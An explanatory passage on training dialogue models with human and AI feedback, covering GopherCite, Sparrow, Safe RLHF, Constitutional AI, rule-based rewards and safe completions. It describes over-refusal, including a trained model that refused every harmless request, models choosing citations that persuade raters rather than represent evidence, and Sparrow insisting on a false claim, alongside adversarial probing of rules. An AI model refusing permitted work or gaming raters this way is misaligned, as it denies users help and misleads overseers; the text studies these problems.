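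Menick and colleagues tested the system on Google search questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on ELI5 questions. The percentages below are the shares of answers that raters found both supported and plausible.

| Method | Natural Questions (%) | ELI5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
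| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8 | 66.9 |

The last row uses 64 samples for Natural Questions and 16 for ELI5. Human-written answers with evidence from Wikipedia scored 83.5% on Natural Questions. The two tests have only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight points. The tests are too small to show whether reinforcement learning helps once reranking is in place, but reranking itself produces a large gain in both columns.

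The reward score also let GopherCite abstain. If even the best candidate scores below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know". Developers can adjust the threshold without retraining the model. Raising it reduces *coverage*, the share of questions the system attempts, but improves the quality of the answers it gives. At 70% coverage, quality rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5.

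Abstaining withholds good answers as well as bad ones. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answers them all. If it answers only 70, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it withholds about 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. On ELI5, the 30 withheld answers include about 11 good ones and 19 bad ones. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. The reward score was a better guide to when to abstain than the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Later methods reward abstention during training instead of adding it afterwards.

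### Sparrow's rules and ratings

Sparrow extended GopherCite's method to conversations and added rules. Glaese and colleagues started with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and a prompt that showed it how a good assistant behaves. Their baseline was this prompted model without fine-tuning.

The 23 rules cover stereotypes, hate and harassment, pretending to be human, misinformation, professional advice, and basic helpfulness, such as staying on topic. Each is short enough to understand on its own, for example "Do not make statements which are threatening". Some have exceptions, such as the rule against financial advice, which allows general questions about investment. The prompted model rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so the researchers based the harm rules on existing research on harmful language. An in-house lawyer helped with the rules on professional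 advice.

Glaese and colleagues collected preferences and judgments of rule violations in separate tasks. In the preference task, a rater saw an unfinished conversation and usually four possible replies, two with evidence from a search and two without. Before choosing the best reply, the rater judged whether each one was plausible and whether its evidence, if it had any, supported it. Because some replies used a search and others didn't, the rater's choices also taught the model when to search. The researchers used about 73,000 comparisons, including GopherCite's data.

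In the second task, adversarial probing, a participant received one rule, tried to make Sparrow violate it, and then marked whether Sparrow had broken it. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations and used them to train a rule reward model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one reward model can handle all the rules.

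The researchers then used both kinds of reward model in reinforcement learning. The reward for each reply was its preference score plus its average score across the rules, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. Sparrow wrote both sides of many training conversations. Some began with ELI5 questions, some with conversations started by people, and some with hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. When the researchers trained a version on preferences alone, raters liked its replies much more than the prompted model's, but it broke more rules. Adding either hostile questions or the rule reward reduced violations, and adding both reduced them most.

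### Choosing among eight replies

To answer a user, Sparrow writes four replies without searching. It also writes two search queries, retrieves up to four extracts and writes a reply from each. Both reward models score the eight candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest value of

$$R = \frac{e^{R_{\mathrm{pr}}}}{e^{R_{\mathrm{pr}}} + e^{\bar{R}_{\mathrm{pr}}}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\mathrm{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

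Here $R_{\mathrm{pr}}$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{R}_{\mathrm{pr}}$ is the average preference score on a validation set, $n$ is the number of rules, and $R_{\mathrm{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule-following probabilities.

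This formula treats rules more leniently than LaMDA's filter, which discarded any draft below a safety threshold. Suppose a reply scores one point above average on preference and has a 0.1 probability of following one rule and a 0.99 probability of following each of the other 22. Its score is about 0.73 × 0.90, or 0.65. An average reply with a 0.99 probability of following every rule scores 0.50 × 0.99, or about 0.49. The first reply ranks higher despite a 90% chance of breaking one rule, because averaging over many rules dilutes the low probability for that one.

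On turns that called for factual answers, raters judged whether each reply with evidence was plausible and supported by that evidence. The table shows the share of these replies that were both, and how often each system offered evidence when raters thought it necessary. The last column multiplies the two rates to estimate how often a user who needed evidence got a plausible, well-supported answer.

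| System | Supported and plausible (%) | Offered evidence when needed (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 57 | 84 | 48 |
| Prompted, always searches | 61 | 100 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68 | 87 | 59 |
| Prompted, chooses whether to search | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71 | 88 | 62 |
| SFT, best of 8 | 76 | 91 | 69 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 78 | 84 | 66 |

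Most of the gain came from reranking, which raised the SFT model from 57% to 76%. Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning added two points, which is well within the margin of error because the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points. In the last column, the reranked SFT model scores slightly higher than Sparrow because it offered evidence more often.

Reinforcement learning may still help when a system can't generate many samples. With only two candidates, one written with a search and one without, the reinforcement learning model reached 68%. There is no two-candidate result for supervised fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. Reranking also depends on human feedback, because people's preferences trained the reward model that picks the reply. That feedback improved answers more when used to choose among replies than when used to change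 the model that writes them.

In a direct comparison on GopherCite's ELI5 test, Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%. The difference is within the margin of error, even though Sparrow had a quarter of the parameters and sampled 4 answers instead of 16. The same version of GopherCite had scored 67% on this test in its own study. That eight-point drop between two rounds of rating is a good reason not to give much weight to small differences between studies.

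### Adversarial probing

When participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original prompted model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which implies about 24%. These figures cover 18 of the 23 rules. Ordinary users would presumably see fewer violations because they aren't trying to cause them.

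Despite the average improvement, training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that one reason is the search tool, which often finds convincing support for medical claims or even for stereotypes. In one conversation, a participant asked how to sue someone who had slapped them. Sparrow explained that they could sue for battery, quoted a legal website, and advised them on evidence of emotional distress. The participant marked this as a definite violation. The quotations made the advice better grounded and probably more persuasive, but did not make it comply with the rule against legal advice.

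Their second explanation is that they collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. The rule against insults had 562 ratings, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. But lack of data can't fully explain the failures, because the rule against medical advice is among them with 1,168 ratings, while the rule against sexual aggression isn't, with only 284. A third possibility is that many raters in the preference task had never worked with the rules and unknowingly chose replies that broke them.

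### Specific rules and general harm

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether asking about rules one at a time was worthwhile. They collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted model, half aimed at specific rules and half at a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.53 when they combined the specific judgements into one judgement of whether any rule was broken, and 0.37 for the general rule. Neither figure is high, but the specific questions left less room for each rater's own idea of harm.

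Specific rules also helped participants find violations. People probing for harm in general rarely thought to ask for financial advice, even though the instructions listed it. But at least 19 of 566 conversations probing the general rule revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

A classifier that received the text of each rule also outperformed one trained to detect any violation. The rule-based classifier had an AUC of 0.85 and the general one 0.77, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random violating conversation above a random compliant one. With half the training data, the rule-based classifier still scored 0.81. This comparison is less clear evidence for specific rules than the one on agreement, because the two classifiers also differed in design. The rule-based one answered a question in words, and the general one used a new output layer.

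### Correctness and bias

Ratings of whether an answer is supported and plausible don't measure factual accuracy, so the researchers ran a small separate test. Participants held 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted model that never searched, asking factual questions of their own choice. Some of the paper's authors then checked the answers against outside sources. They rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63% for the prompted model. They considered 63% of Sparrow's answers fully true, against 44% for the prompted model.

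The 19-point improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers were judging their own system, and the two models did not receive the same questions. The baseline had no access to search, so the test can't separate the effect of training from the effect of search. Even on friendly questions, nearly one answer in five was false or mostly false.

Bias got worse on two tests. Winogender asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer that she had fixed the car." The bias score is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits a stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer goes against one. Reinforcement learning raised this score from 0.06 to 0.10. BBQ includes questions for which the passage gives too little information and the correct answer is "I don't know". On these questions, bias increased in 10 of 11 categories, and the average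 score rose from 0.05 to 0.10.

The BBQ bias score rose after reinforcement learning because the model said "I don't know" less often and, when it guessed, tended to guess the stereotype. Its error rate on these questions rose from 13% to 35%. The score counts each biased answer, so more guessing raises it even if the individual guesses are no more biased than before. Like LaMDA's ratings, rules applied to one reply at a time can't catch this pattern.

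### Why a supported answer can be false

Menick and colleagues showed that evidence can support an answer that isn't true by having people rate the same GopherCite answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. Raters who saw the evidence judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but those who compared the answers with the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect ones judged only 22.4% true. Gopher without this training scored 31.0% on truth, though it gave uninformative answers more often.

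Some of these errors come from taking a source literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest they knew these answers weren't really true but thought the quotations supported them.

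Requiring models to support answers with quotations can encourage false answers. To give a true answer about Red Bull, the model would need to quote a page explaining that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, and few people have written one. The model did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because many articles debunk the 10% myth. Other true claims can't be supported with a short quotation at all. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require a list of every president's occupations.

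A source can also be wrong, or accurate but taken out of context. Sparrow told a user that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* was the most performed Shakespeare play, with 118 stagings, and quoted a web page with that number, but the page counted only productions in a sample of 1,000. In another conversation, Sparrow named swimming as the fastest sport, at 7.88 seconds per 100 metres, when 7.88 was actually a rating out of ten. When the user questioned the time, Sparrow insisted that many people had swum that fast. Raters and reward models that see only the quoted extract are unlikely to catch such mistakes.

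Selective quotation is harder to fix because training can reward it. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method gives models an incentive to choose references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. For example, a model could cite one striking study and leave out several failed replications. Both Nakano's and Menick's teams suggested debate as a remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the claim, but none of the three systems used it.

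### Citations in current models

Search and citations are now standard features of dialogue models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required combining several sources. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a relevant page. Depending on the model, the pages supported between 39% and 77% of the claims attached to them, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest at 77% and GPT-5.4 at 48%. The researchers call this measure factual accuracy, but it is closer to groundedness because it compares claims with the cited pages.

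More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages remained relevant, and the researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too much to read. Their scoring method may exaggerate the problem because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model didn't mean to attribute to that source. A language model judged the citations, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions.

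Other studies report quite different figures, partly because they count different things. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These results are compatible because a response is fully supported only if every statement in it is supported. If a response contains five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of support, it has only a 17% chance of being fully supported.

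Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis that found one in nine claims unsupported by the cited sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of long research reports, where support ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. According to the same paper, such scores can be too high if they overlook fabricated web addresses, which make up 3% to 13% of those cited. Sparrow's 78% comes from a different kind of test, with short replies and one quotation each, so comparing it with these results doesn't show that citations have become worse since 2022.

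Even when a citation is correct, the model may have made little use of the cited source in producing the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model adds a citation can be unrelated to where it got the statement. GopherCite had the same limitation, since its training rewarded agreement between claim and quotation but did not ensure that the claim came from the quotation.

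Ordinary preference ratings are unlikely to correct these faults. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from search-enabled models. Citations that supported a claim made users more likely to prefer an answer (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model trained on such votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. GopherCite's and Sparrow's raters chose a favourite answer but also judged whether the evidence supported each one, and the reward models learned to predict both judgements.

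Besides supporting the claim, a source must suit the user's purpose. For health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A study of healthy young adults may support a sentence about a drug but still be a bad basis for advising an elderly patient.

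Some developers of reward models now separate these checks, much as Sparrow's developers separated harms. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) first checks only whether each main claim cites a retrieved document on the same subject, so a claim that overstates its source passes. Later checks cover whether the answer draws on independent sources, how it handles conflicts between them, and whether it overstates its sources.

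## How does feedback reduce harm without needless refusals?

Training that only penalises harm rewards refusal, even of requests that merely sound dangerous, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful reply. For example, a cautious model may decline to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Developers have tried to prevent this problem, called over-refusal, by judging harm separately from helpfulness, by limiting harm instead of minimising it, and by specifying more exactly what a good reply to a risky request looks like.

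### The conflict in Anthropic's data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) documented the problem at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, workers asked for help with ordinary things and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more harmful* one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 from red-teaming. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

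Reward models trained on just one of these collections did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they usually preferred the wrong reply. We should expect this when a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, because the most helpful reply is also the most harmful.

Mixing the two collections largely solved the problem for reward models, especially large ones. When the researchers increased the weight on the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones before scoring the reply.

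Reinforcement learning brought back the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Many early versions of the model gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because "I can't answer that" is enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt. To learn this reply, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be useful. The model's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the training data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise.

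The way they collected the data made this worse. Red-teaming workers picked the worse reply and continued the conversation from there, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely how to respond well to a harmful request. An excellent reply might explain the danger and try to talk the user out of the plan, which the researchers compared to a hostage negotiator's work. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised other developers to have workers choose the best reply instead.

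The finished model was much less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, and it was still very helpful. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to professional writers' replies about 57% of the time, although nobody tried to provoke it in that test.

### How the weight on harm changes the winner

The simplest way to combine the two goals is to give each reply a helpfulness score $r$ and a harm score $c$, then rank replies by

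$$r - \nu c,$$

where $\nu$ is a fixed weight on harm. Suppose a user who is locked out of a flat asks how to open the door. Reply A gives full instructions for picking the lock. Reply B explains how to find a locksmith, what proof of residence to bring and which locks usually open without damage. Reply C is a bare refusal. The scores below are invented, with harm above zero counting as unsafe.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harm | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 5 |
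|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full instructions | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| B: safe alternative | 2 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| C: bare refusal | −1 | −2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

Replies A and B swap ranks when the weight passes two thirds. Once it passes 2, the refusal ranks above both. Reply B was already safe, so ranking the refusal first does not make the user any safer. The refusal comes first because the formula still raises a reply's score for lower harm, even when the alternative is already safe.

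Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 on a real model. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still did less well than the researchers' method, which changes the weight during training.

### Separate reward models in Llama 2

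In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, they used the safety score for prompts they had marked as risky and for any reply that fell below a safety threshold, and the helpfulness score for everything else. Extra caution about a recipe or an essay therefore did not increase the reward.

How well this works depends on how accurately people mark the questions. If someone had marked the locked-out user's question as risky, safety alone would have decided the ranking, and the bare refusal would have ranked first. Dai and colleagues also object that developers have to adjust such combinations by hand, which makes them slow to adapt to new uses.

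### Safe RLHF and its adjustable penalty

Safe RLHF puts a limit on harm. Workers first label each reply safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then compare pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, $r_\phi$. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model, $c_\psi$, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies.

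The cost model needs the labels because comparisons only determine differences between scores, and a limit needs a fixed point to start from. An extra term in the training loss pushes unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it. Reinforcement learning then solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c_\psi(x,y)\big] + d \le 0.$$

The averages are over training prompts $x$ and the model's replies $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The developers choose $d$, and a larger value requires a lower average harm score. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty also keeps the model near its starting point.

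Reinforcement learning can't apply a hard limit directly, so the researchers turn it into a penalty whose weight can change. Write $J_R$ for the average helpfulness score and $J_C$ for the average harm score plus $d$. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ plays the part of the fixed weight $\nu$ in the lock example. Training alternates between improving the model at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ itself. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives the update as

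$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $k$ counts the updates and $\alpha$ sets their size. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the model is over the limit, with $J_C = 2$. The multiplier rises to about 1.22, and harm now costs more. If the next version of the model is comfortably inside the limit, with $J_C = -1$, the multiplier falls back to about 1.08 and helpfulness regains some of its influence. In practice, the software uses a moving average of recent harm scores to estimate $J_C$.

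Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added to the next round the prompts that had exposed its weaknesses. The share of replies to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that raters would prefer the final model's reply to the original's about 89% of the time. Harmlessness ratings rose by 238 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 80%.

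Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Workers agreed on 69% of helpfulness choices and 67% of safety choices, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. To give a single preference, each worker has to decide individually how much harm to accept in a useful answer.

These are large gains, but they come from a weak starting model that gave harmful replies to more than half of the test prompts. The tests covered single questions, not longer conversations. Higher helpfulness ratings also don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

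The method also has a gap because its limit applies to average harm, which lets very cautious replies offset dangerous ones. With the scores from the lock example, two copies of reply A and one bare refusal have an average harm score of zero, so with $d = 0$ a model could meet the limit while giving unsafe replies two thirds of the time.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that changed both the limit and how it is enforced. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence statistical guarantee of safety. RAD addresses the averaging problem more directly by constraining the whole distribution of harm scores. SafeDPO reaches a similar goal through supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates a reply.

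### AI feedback under written principles

Safe RLHF still needs people to read and label harmful text. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harm with a language model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles. It kept human feedback for helpfulness and started from a model trained only on that feedback.

This model answers harmful requests, criticizes each answer using one of the principles, and rewrites the answer. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a language model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers train a single reward model on its choices about harm and people's choices about helpfulness, then use the reward model for reinforcement learning as usual.

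The training was meant to reduce both harmful and evasive replies by teaching the model to explain its objections when it declined a request. In the paper's tests, models trained this way were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human harm labels. This suggests that people don't need to label each harmful reply, though they still have to choose the principles.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a broad instruction, such as to choose the less harmful reply, leaves the AI grader to define harm. A company with a public chatbot usually needs to specify which requests to refuse and how to word the refusal.

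### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards start from such a specification, which sorts requests into three groups. The model should comply with safe requests, including those that only mention a dangerous subject. It should refuse harmful requests, such as those for criminal advice, with a short apology and no lecture. When a user talks about self-harm, it should respond with sympathy but decline to describe methods.

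Mu and colleagues break each ideal reply into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the reply. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is a number from the grader, usually one of the probabilities, and $w_i$ is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these numbers, depending on the type of request.

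To set the weights, the researchers generate four replies to each training prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these are an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. They then fit the weights so that, as far as possible, each better reply scores at least one point higher in total reward than each worse one. There are so few weights that an ordinary laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. Sparrow's rule reward model needed more than 14,000 labelled conversations.

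For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on human safety judgements. Experienced annotators rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7, following detailed guidelines. After the first training attempt, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score.

The cause was a small imbalance in the data. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the model scored needless refusals almost as highly as useful answers, even though safety data made up just 1% of its training set. The researchers added refusals to the low-ranked replies for harmless prompts and retrained the model, and their results are from this corrected version.

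Human labels also reflected annotators' local assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies to self-harm messages that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing a mistake like this in human data often means collecting new labels, whereas a developer can edit a written rule in minutes.

### Measuring both errors together

The failed run shows why a safety score means little on its own. A useful evaluation needs requests the model should refuse, to measure harmful compliance, and requests it should answer, to measure over-refusal. The public XSTest collection contains safe prompts with alarming words, including the one about the Python process. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, from which Mu and colleagues selected 790 unsafe requests.

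Researchers on the team also graded replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each reply. They considered 283 of the prompts harmless and 70 worth refusing. The first three columns of results below come from this test, and the last comes from an automated grader.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 (%) | Safe replies to unsafe WildChat requests (%) |
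|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 |

F1 combines the first two results. If $s$ is the share of replies without unsafe content and $u$ is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2su}{s+u}.$$

The formula gives a low result if either score is low, so a model that refuses everything gets zero. Rule-based rewards clearly did better than human safety data by this measure. They reduced needless refusals from about 15% to 3% and let few unsafe replies through.

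A higher F1 score doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer, though. The model with no safety training scored higher than the one trained on human safety data, even though it gave unsafe replies to nearly a third of the WildChat requests. Its safety result in the first column looks good mainly because most of the 353 requests were harmless. F1 also weights the two percentages equally, as if refusing a homework question were as bad as giving instructions for a crime.

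Human safety data worked better than rule-based rewards on unsafe requests. The model trained on human data gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of WildChat requests, compared with 4% for the model trained with rule-based rewards. Under two other automated graders, the rates were about 1% and 4% to 5%, respectively. Accepting more unsafe replies in exchange for fewer refusals seems reasonable for rude jokes, but much less so for weapons.

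The over-refusal rate also depends on the test prompts. The model trained on human safety data refused 4.5% of harmless requests on XSTest but 15% in the researchers' own test. Rule-based rewards lowered the XSTest rate to 0.5%.

The quality of the grader also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's largest grader judged the yes-or-no statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests but were about equally safe, so a developer who checked only for unsafe replies would have missed the difference.

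### Rewarding the safest useful reply

Rule-based rewards classify the request first and then check whether the reply is of the right type. Classification is difficult when the same question could come from a student or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned when to refuse. The researchers asked o3 for the electrical settings needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It gave detailed figures when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused the same request when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

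OpenAI's safe-completions method judges the reply rather than the request. OpenAI first changed its policy on illegal activity, so the test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but detailed instructions are not. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still decline, even if the information would otherwise be harmless.

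In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The safety score $s_i$ is 1 when reply $i$ complies fully with the policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a minor one. A reply can get a high helpfulness score $h_i$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a good alternative.

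In the lock example, suppose the full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, for a reward of 0.3. The safe alternative might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so its reward might be 0.1. More caution wouldn't raise that reward, because the safety score stops at 1. However, the formula doesn't strictly limit harm. If the grader considered the full instructions only a minor violation and gave them 0.8 for safety, their reward would be higher than the safe alternative's.

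Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by training two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions, which isolates the effect of the training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a released model trained with safe completions, but that comparison also reflects every other improvement between the two products. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A reasoning model graded the replies and sorted the prompts into harmless, malicious and dual-use, meaning the request could serve either purpose.

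In the controlled pair, safe completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, though malicious requests about illegal activity got slightly more unsafe replies. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose a little on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Between the released models, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

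The helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3. A model trained to add advice and alternatives to its refusals will therefore score higher on malicious prompts almost automatically, which makes the large gain there less impressive. The small gains on harmless prompts are better evidence that the model became more useful to ordinary users.

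Three to five human reviewers then compared each pair of replies to 2,000 of the prompts. They hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so they used their own judgement of safety. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. The share of replies with the worst safety rating fell by a third.

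The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A count of policy violations would not show this improvement because a vague hint and complete instructions each count as one violation.

In the released models, safe completions improved some kinds of safety but not others. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster model, gpt-5-main, was significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about violent and non-violent crime. OpenAI credits this improvement to the new training. The model was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI reviewed the sexual content by hand and considered the violations mild, but planned further work on both hate speech and sexual content.

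*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's existing decisions about when to refuse but steers the text of the refusal towards explanations and alternatives. This is more cautious than safe completions, because the model still declines everything it would have declined before.

### Current safety scores

OpenAI now tests harmful compliance and over-refusal together when it releases a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a chart comparing how safely each model handles harmful requests with how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive warnings and judgemental remarks. This is stronger evidence of progress than a higher safety score alone, because refusing more requests could not have improved both measures.

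Across OpenAI's main tests of text conversations, Astra was at least as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did better on long conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger.

OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in everyday use. It warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because its policies, prompts and graders change. Average safety scores do not show how a model behaves under determined attack.

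Whether a refusal is needless now also depends on the user. OpenAI trained Astra to be more conservative with users its systems flag as high-risk, and it applies stricter limits to users who are, or appear to be, under 18. On tests of the limits for minors, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, which include self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These tests measure how well a model protects teenagers from risky replies, so a model could score higher by refusing their harmless questions too.

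## How is a reduction in hallucination measured?

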